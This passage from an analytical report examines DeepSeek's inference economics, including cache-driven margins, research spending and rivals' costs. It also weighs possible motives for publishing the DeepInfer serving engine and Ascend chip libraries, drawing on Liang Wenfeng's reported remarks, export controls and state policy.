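The $10 figure is an illustration, not an estimate of DeepSeek's costs. Zephyr assumed costs of $1.50 to $6 per chip-hour, which gives a gross margin of 84.2% to 96.1% if customers pay for every token. At SemiAnalysis's figure of $1.86, a host would break even by earning less than 5% of the $38 in revenue per chip-hour.

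Such low figures cover little more than the chips. 龙 notes that Zephyr's margins leave out networks between regions, engineers' salaries and model training. The margins also seem to leave out the cache store, which much of the revenue depends on. If the 100 PiB store serves a single cluster of 2,000 chips, DeepSeek has to buy and run about 56 TB of solid-state drives for each chip. 腾讯科技's $10 is therefore a more sensible starting point than $1.86, though it may be too high.

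Owning chips also brings costs that an hourly rate can hide. 腾讯科技 gives the example of CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips. In the second quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $2.575 billion and an adjusted operating profit of $1.510 billion before interest, tax and depreciation. Depreciation and amortisation, which spread purchase costs over the years of use, were $1.393 billion, and interest on its debts was $640 million. CoreWeave lost $626 million that quarter, even though its revenue had more than doubled in a year.

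Some of the people 龙 quotes concluded from the $38 that OpenAI and Anthropic must earn gross margins of about 95% on their APIs. 腾讯科技, citing the American technology publication The Information, gives much lower margins of about 33% for OpenAI in 2025 and an expected 40% for Anthropic. These figures cover each company's whole business, including subscribers who pay a fixed fee however much they use the service. The companies also need spare chips for busy hours. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek could therefore each earn a high margin on a chip that is fully used, with all of that use paid for, but a modest margin overall.

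Little public evidence shows how much of DeepSeek's traffic is paid for. 大G看科技 reports that DeepSeek's models handled 100 trillion tokens a week on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many AI companies. That is about 14 trillion a day, or 9% of what the October cluster processed, and other hosts may have served part of it. Most of DeepSeek's API customers presumably buy from it directly, so their share could be much larger. 华尔街见闻, a Chinese financial news site, put DeepSeek's annualised revenue at more than $1 billion in a September headline. With Zephyr's mix, one cluster would earn about $670 million a year at off-peak prices if every token were paid for. DeepSeek therefore seems to have many paying customers, but it is impossible to work out what proportion of the tokens they buy without knowing how many clusters it runs.

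Research is a separate expense, and none of DeepSeek's three disclosures includes it. 腾讯科技 cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI of how much other companies spent on computing in 2025:

| | Research and development | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $8.3 billion | $8.0 billion |
| Anthropic | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion |

A company can make a good profit on every token it sells and still lose money overall because of its research spending, much of which goes to experiments rather than a model's final training run. If DeepSeek spent as much on research computing as on serving, as OpenAI roughly did, each chip in the $10 example would have to bring in $20 an hour. DeepSeek would then have to collect about 53% of the theoretical $38 instead of 26%. A host that only runs DeepSeek's published models does not have this research expense.

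## Why DeepSeek publishes its serving software

DeepSeek has explained most of its releases in a sentence or two specific to each one. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said much more, but mainly about why DeepSeek gives away its models. The decision to publish the serving software is harder to explain, because anyone could already download the models, so cheaper serving was one of the few advantages DeepSeek still had over other companies that sell access to them.

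### DeepSeek's own reasons

When DeepSeek announced Open Source Week in February 2025, it said its engineers were "sharing our small-but-sincere progress with full transparency". It wrote that every line of shared code becomes "collective momentum that accelerates the journey" towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.

In its April 2025 note, DeepSeek said it wanted "to give back to the community as much as we can" because it trained its models with PyTorch and had built its engine on vLLM. It also mentioned growing demand from people who wanted to run V3 and R1 themselves. The obstacles outweighed these reasons at the time, so DeepSeek kept the engine private.

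When DeepSeek published its libraries for Huawei's Ascend chips on 30 September 2026, it gave a national purpose for doing so. According to the announcement, as quoted by 龙, DeepSeek wanted GPU software that is 自主可控 ("independent and under one's own control"), a common phrase in Chinese policy. The first step was an easy-to-use programming language that still gets the most out of the hardware. DeepSeek hoped the Ascend version of TileLang would serve as an example for other AI chips.

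Three weeks later, DeepSeek justified DeepInfer mainly by cost. As 杨 summarises the argument, the model determines what AI can do, but the inference framework helps determine whether a company can offer it to a huge number of people at a reasonable price. DeepSeek hoped its experience would help others build private and public cloud services that use less computing power and energy. In the English version, which Global Times carried, DeepSeek also looked forward to AI services that are "more equitable, transparent, and trustworthy".

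The production code of 1 December extended the purpose given in September from single operations to a working service. Dale writes that other model companies, cloud providers and developers no longer have to work out from scratch how to run such a system on Ascend.

The changes in wording are weak evidence that DeepSeek's motives changed, because a company naturally stresses the benefits of each release. The September statement is more informative than the others, because DeepSeek could easily have presented the Ascend libraries as purely technical work.

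### What Liang Wenfeng has said

In July 2024, seven months before the first libraries were released, Liang gave an interview to the journalist Lily Yu, which the newsletter ChinaTalk translated. Yu asked whether competitors would quickly copy DeepSeek's newly published multi-head latent attention. Liang replied that "moats created by closed source are temporary" when a technology is disruptive, and that secrecy had not stopped others from catching up with OpenAI. He said DeepSeek's protection was a team that keeps learning and can innovate again. He also said that technology has no secrets, but that copying it takes time and money.

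He told Yu that DeepSeek loses nothing by publishing, that engineers enjoy seeing others follow their work, and that the company earns respect. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one". But public software needs more maintenance than papers do, and in April 2025 DeepSeek decided that it did not have the people to maintain a public engine.

Liang returned to the subject in an almost four-hour meeting with investors, which OODA Loop's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence* dates to 20 May 2026. DeepSeek was raising about 50 billion yuan in its first funding round open to outside investors. A transcript leaked in July. 李 and 温 (2026), in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, report that institutional investors in DeepSeek confirmed it was genuine. DeepSeek did not respond when 刘 (2026), in *梁文锋4小时投资会讲话流出*, asked about it. Momentum Works, which translated part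 of it into English as *Full Transcript of DeepSeek Founder Liang Wenfeng's Fundraising Meeting* (2026), warns that Liang has not confirmed the recording.

The transcript is probably a fair record of what he told them, but he wanted their money, so he had a reason to present openness as good business.

According to 李 and 温, Liang said that DeepSeek had intended to be open source from the start, while Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, seemed to have been pushed into it. 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a selection of quotations from the meeting, also reports him saying that DeepSeek's vision requires open source and that the vision is what holds its staff together. He expected DeepSeek's strongest models to be open too, because he saw no benefit in closing them.

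Liang Wenfeng's broader argument was that AI might eventually account for a tenth of the economy, and that no company could keep so much for itself. He therefore thought DeepSeek should limit what it takes, a policy he called restraint. A collection of 52 of his remarks, *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (elsewhere, 2026), quotes him describing open source as giving up profit in exchange for other things, such as employees' sense of achievement.

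Liang also told the investors that open source has no effect at all on DeepSeek's business model. That is consistent with giving up profit only if DeepSeek keeps its prices low.

### What publication costs DeepSeek

Liang said that DeepSeek sets its API prices so that new equipment pays for itself in ten months, and he equated this with a sixfold profit. The number fits a useful life of five years, which he assumed for Nvidia's chips:

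60 months / 10 months = 6.

For Huawei's chips he assumed three years at most, which would give 3.6.

Say that a request costs DeepSeek 1 to serve and that it charges 6. Liang compared this with a company that tries to earn a hundredfold profit. The table shows what another host would earn on each request if it charged the same price:

| Host's cost | At a price of 6 | At a price of 100 |
|---|---|---|
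| 3 | 3 | 97 |
| 10 | −4 | 90 |
| 20 | −14 | 80 |

Liang's example was a host with 20 times DeepSeek's costs. Such a host could easily undercut a company that charges 100, but it would lose a lot of money at a price of 6. DeepSeek can therefore publish its models and keep its customers as long as its prices are low and its costs are far below everyone else's, though it gives up the chance to charge 100.

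Liang's argument supports publishing the models, but taken alone it is a reason to keep the engine private. According to 凤凰网科技, he thought that even Alibaba or Tencent would have several times DeepSeek's costs because they lacked its optimisations. Five months later, DeepSeek published many of those optimisations. If a host charged 6 per request and DeepInfer reduced its cost from 10 to 5, the host would go from losing 4 on each request to earning 1.

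The newsletter writer Linas calls the pricing rule a way of turning open weights into a moat, and points out that the sixfold profit agrees with the 545% margin of March 2025. This agreement is less significant than it looks, because DeepSeek based the 545% on chip rental costs and on a price that many users did not pay, whereas Liang was talking about the purchase price of equipment.

The cache system that DeepSeek withheld may preserve much of its cost advantage. Suppose that a host has the same chips as DeepSeek and runs DeepInfer just as fast. Its customers send requests of 98,440 tokens, the average in DeepSeek's December figures, and get answers of 400 tokens. At the maximum speeds that 龙 gave for October, a chip processes 80,000 new input tokens or generates 16,000 output tokens a second. The chip time for each request then depends on the cache hit rate:

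| Cache hit rate | New input tokens | Chip time | Multiple of DeepSeek's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.2% (DeepSeek) | 2,756 | 59 ms | 1 |
| 90% | 9,844 | 148 ms | 2.5 |
| 80% | 19,688 | 271 ms | 4.6 |
| 70% | 29,532 | 394 ms | 6.6 |
| 0% | 98,440 | 1,256 ms | 21 |

If DeepSeek charges six times its cost, a host that charges customers the same total breaks even at a cache hit rate of about 73%. Without a cache, the host needs 21 times as much chip time as DeepSeek, almost exactly the disadvantage in Liang's example. The estimate leaves out the cost of storage and the smaller batches that a host with fewer users would run.

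So the engine alone won't let a newcomer compete for agent traffic. But a host that keeps each customer's session on one machine, as vLLM's settings do, could well exceed 73%. Hosts may also have more room than the sixfold rule implies, because DeepSeek's theoretical $38 per chip-hour is about 20 times SemiAnalysis's estimate of what a GB200 chip costs its owner.

Keeping DeepInfer secret had also become less useful. The free engines vLLM and SGLang supported V4.1-Flash from its launch, and by October vLLM's developers had built their own versions of decoder replay and DSpark. DeepSeek therefore gave up only its lead over these engines by publishing DeepInfer.

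Another of Liang's remarks suggests a higher cost. He told investors that doubling the current price would hardly reduce the number of tokens people use, and that a further cut would hardly increase it. In that case, most of the tokens another host sells replace tokens DeepSeek would have sold. The remark also fits badly with DeepSeek's reason for publishing DeepInfer, which it said in October was to bring AI to more people by making it cheaper. In May Liang had said that still lower prices would add little to people's happiness, because everyone could already afford the service.

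### The order of the releases

A motive has to fit what DeepSeek kept as well as what it gave away:

| Date | What DeepSeek released | Chips | What it kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Libraries and a description of its service | Mainly Nvidia's H800 | The engine |
| 30 September 2026 | Matching libraries | Huawei's Ascend 950 | The engine |
| 20 October 2026 | DeepInfer | Nvidia's Blackwell, Ascend 950 | Cache manager, load balancer |
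| 1 December 2026 | Production code | Ascend 950DT | Cache manager, load balancer, a piece of hand-tuned machine code |

Judging by its licences, DeepSeek also evidently cared more about wide use than about getting improvements back. It chose the MIT licence for 3FS and Apache 2.0 for the December code, and both let a cloud company change the software, sell a service that runs on it and keep the changes secret. DeepSeek could have used the AGPL, which requires anyone who modifies a program and offers it over a network to share the modified code with its users. That would have brought more improvements back to DeepSeek but put off many companies.

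### Wider and more uniform use

Liang described this motive five months before DeepInfer came out. According to 凤凰网科技, he hoped other companies would succeed in running DeepSeek's models, even in competition with it. His only worry was that they would get some detail wrong, making the answers worse or raising the costs.

deepseek-recipe addresses the worry about quality, and the engine addresses the worry about cost. Of everything Liang is known to have said, this remark is the closest to a direct explanation of the October release.

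He also hoped that thousands or even tens of thousands of companies would build on DeepSeek's models, according to 刘. He had similarly told Yu in 2024 that DeepSeek would concentrate on research while others built products for businesses and consumers.

Some outsiders see a commercial motive for publishing the software. Sacra's investor research report *DeepSeek Pushes Open Model Standard* argues that DeepSeek wants its models to become the standard. Once developers, hosts and business software have adapted to one family of models, paying customers often end up using the original company's API. Other hosts have helped to spread the models. Caixin Global's *Boost Inference to Follow in DeepSeek's Footsteps* (2025) reports that SiliconFlow, a Chinese company that runs models for others, gained many users after DeepSeek became popular.

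DeepSeek needs API customers. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* points out that business customers are the company's biggest source of revenue, but that it earns nothing when a business runs the models on its own machines. But Liang has not presented openness as a way to win API customers. He is quoted elsewhere as saying that selling API access does not attract him much, and that DeepSeek needs only a few people to maintain it, with no sales staff or customer service. In Momentum Works' translation, he sounds less relaxed and says DeepSeek may one day have to rely on its business customers for income. The plan Sacra attributes to DeepSeek is plausible, but it remains an inference.

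A desire for wide use does not explain DeepInfer's design well. The engine needs 128 recent chips to run efficiently, handles only offline jobs and supports a single model. If DeepSeek had wanted to reach as many operators as possible, it could have followed its April 2025 plan and put its improvements directly into vLLM and SGLang, which run on older and smaller systems. DeepInfer's restrictions also limit the energy savings that DeepSeek hoped for, since only a few operators can replace their present engine with it. Most of the benefit will have to come through other engines that copy its methods.

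### Reputation and recruiting

Liang's team was young and little known when he told Yu that openness earns respect and attracts talent. The people who built DeepSeek-V2 were mostly new graduates, doctoral students and others a few years out of university, and none had come back from a job or degree abroad. Such engineers have few famous employers on their CVs, so published code is one of the best ways to show what they can do. Candidates can also read the code before they apply.

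By 2026 Liang seemed more concerned with keeping employees than with recruiting them. 刘 reports that he called a stable team the one interest DeepSeek could not compromise on. He recalled that the team was unhappy when DeepSeek set a high price for a new model for fear of too much demand, and that employees cheered when he cut the price to a quarter. Employees who care this much about who can use their work may value publication more than a bonus.

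The timing does not fit this explanation well. After employees received share options in the 2026 funding round, Liang considered the danger of losing them much smaller. DeepSeek published its most valuable software later, when it needed this benefit less. It also had a strong reputation among engineers before it published any of its serving code. Dale retells a story from Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, visited DeepSeek to ask its young engineers for technical advice. Lee gave no date, but Dale places the visit around the release of V3 in December 2024.

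ChinaTalk adds that Liang discourages glorifying individual researchers and prefers to describe them as ordinary people who work well together. DeepSeek is clearly not trying to make its engineers famous, though they may still take pride in shared work. Liang has said that openness in general helps with recruiting, but we can infer little from that about why DeepSeek published the engine in October 2026 and not a year earlier.

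### Help from outside engineers

In April 2025 DeepSeek mentioned "valuable bug fixes" among the results of Open Source Week. It called them encouraging but did not say that it had published the libraries to get them.

The help from Tencent, Nvidia and Sea AI Lab has been substantial, though. DeepSeek calls itself a tiny team and could not easily have hired Nvidia's engineers, for example, to write FlashMLA kernels for the B200. Companies large enough to run DeepInfer are also likely to have engineers who can improve it.

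Tencent now has two reasons to contribute, since its cloud business can use the software and it became a DeepSeek shareholder in 2026. But it had worked on DeepEP a year earlier, so it was evidently willing to help without owning a stake.

But publishing the engine also creates work for DeepSeek, which was one of its reasons against publication in 2025. And if DeepSeek had expected outsiders to improve its software, it would have published the cache manager too, since they can't help with it while it is private. Outsiders' repairs are therefore more likely to be a welcome result of publication than the reason for it.

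### Chinese chips and export controls

Liang told Yu in 2024 that money had never been the problem, but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He said in the same interview that many Chinese chip projects struggle because they have no technical community to support them and get their information second-hand. He made these comments more than two years before DeepSeek published any code for Ascend.

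At the investor meeting, he predicted that within a year it would be clear that the software for Chinese chips was no longer a problem, according to 凤凰网科技. He thought that CUDA was quickly losing its ability to keep customers with Nvidia. AI can now write much of the missing code, and engineers can use TileLang to quickly rewrite Nvidia's collection of kernels for another chip. DeepSeek's December release came less than seven months after the meeting.

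Liang said that DeepSeek also bought Ascend 950 chips to help Huawei build up the software around them, even though he estimated that four of them do the work of one Nvidia chip. DeepSeek later measured the ratio at roughly three to one. ChinaTalk reports that Huawei allocated 16,000 of the chips to DeepSeek, fewer than it sold to larger internet companies. Liang apparently remarked that those companies needed them more, because DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips".

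Publishing its Ascend code makes sense as part of this investment because other companies, not just DeepSeek, can then use Huawei's chips, report faults and write more software. Huawei would have more revenue to spend on the next generation of chips, and DeepSeek would have a second supplier that does not depend on American permission. Model companies rarely adopt another chip without such help. An engineer in the field quoted by Dale says that adapting a model closely to another chip greatly increases the workload, so these companies prefer chips whose software is already mature.

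DeepSeek's supply is at risk. The United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019 and restricted its access to chips made abroad a year later. Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026) reports that American officials had flagged DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies as security risks, but held off blacklisting them to avoid more tension with Beijing. The officials could still blacklist DeepSeek at any time.

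Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia's chips in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule probably did not cause DeepSeek's releases, because DeepSeek published the Ascend libraries seven weeks before it took effect and DeepInfer a month before. DeepSeek published the production code 12 days after the rule took effect, which was far too soon to have written it in response, although the rule could have affected the date of publication. The rule does make the code more useful to Chinese companies that can no longer rent Nvidia's chips.

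Other Chinese labs face similar limits. Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* describes how these labs designed their 2025 open models to keep running costs low and work on different kinds of hardware, even where this meant giving up some performance.

Supporting Chinese chips can't be DeepSeek's only motive, because it published its libraries for Nvidia first, and DeepInfer supports Nvidia's chips too. DeepSeek could have released only the Ascend version and kept the rest from its American competitors. Liang also told investors that the real bottleneck for Chinese chips is production capacity. Until production grows, better public software increases competition for the chips DeepSeek wants to buy. The motive is well documented for the releases of September and December 2026, but it accounts for only half of DeepInfer's code.

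### State support for open source

No one at DeepSeek has given government policy as a reason for publishing the software, so the evidence that it played a part is circumstantial. In August 2025 China's State Council included support for open-source AI in "AI Plus", its plan for spreading the technology through the economy. DeepSeek described its Ascend libraries as "independent and controllable", a phrase taken from official language. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, reported the DeepInfer release approvingly and at length. A state fund for the AI industry has invested in the company. ChinaTalk concludes from the leaked transcript that Liang does not want to be a public part of a national programme, but has come to accept the role of national champion and sees value in agreeing with Beijing on technological independence.

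The state's financial tie to DeepSeek is small. According to 刘, the state fund put in about 980 million yuan of some 51 billion, or 1.9%, while Liang supplied about 20 billion. Liang told investors, in Momentum Works' translation, that "the government won't give me a single cent" and that DeepSeek has to survive as a company. ChinaTalk warns against taking this literally, since he was trying to reassure investors that he would manage their money carefully, and the Communist Party can influence a company without funding it.

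Baidu, under the same government, gave priority to closed models for years before it released its Ernie 4.5 models openly, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*. National policy left Chinese companies free to choose, and DeepSeek chose openness long before the AI Plus plan. Liang promised Yu in 2024 that the company would not change to closed source. Official approval probably makes publication safer and more rewarding for DeepSeek, but no public evidence shows that it caused any of the releases.

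### Anthropic, Baidu and Moonshot

Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, publishes neither its models' weights nor the software that serves them. Without the weights, no one else could run Claude on Anthropic's engine, so publishing the engine would not bring the company more users, but competitors could study it and reduce their own costs. DeepSeek had already let anyone run its models by publishing their weights, so it can gain something when others run them well.

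According to 李 and 温, Liang said that a commercial company has little reason to make its models efficient, because low costs lead to low prices and leave no profit. That is doubtful. A company whose customers accept a high price keeps everything it saves until its competitors can make the same saving, so it has good reason to work on efficiency and to keep the results private.

Baidu publishes more of its software than Anthropic does, including PaddlePaddle, its open-source framework for building and running models. According to Hugging Face, Baidu can attract developers and influence standards while keeping control of its strategy, because its models, framework and chips form one fairly open system. Baidu has its own chip business, Kunlunxin, so software that runs well on those chips can bring it revenue directly. DeepSeek has no chip business, so when its code for Huawei's Ascend chips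 attracts customers, Huawei makes the sale.

Another Chinese lab, Moonshot, has published the kind of software that DeepSeek held back. The Mooncake store that vLLM uses for old caches comes from the system behind Moonshot's chatbot, Kimi. DeepSeek says its cache manager depends too much on its storage machines to be useful elsewhere. That may be true, but Moonshot separated a program of this kind from its service and released it.
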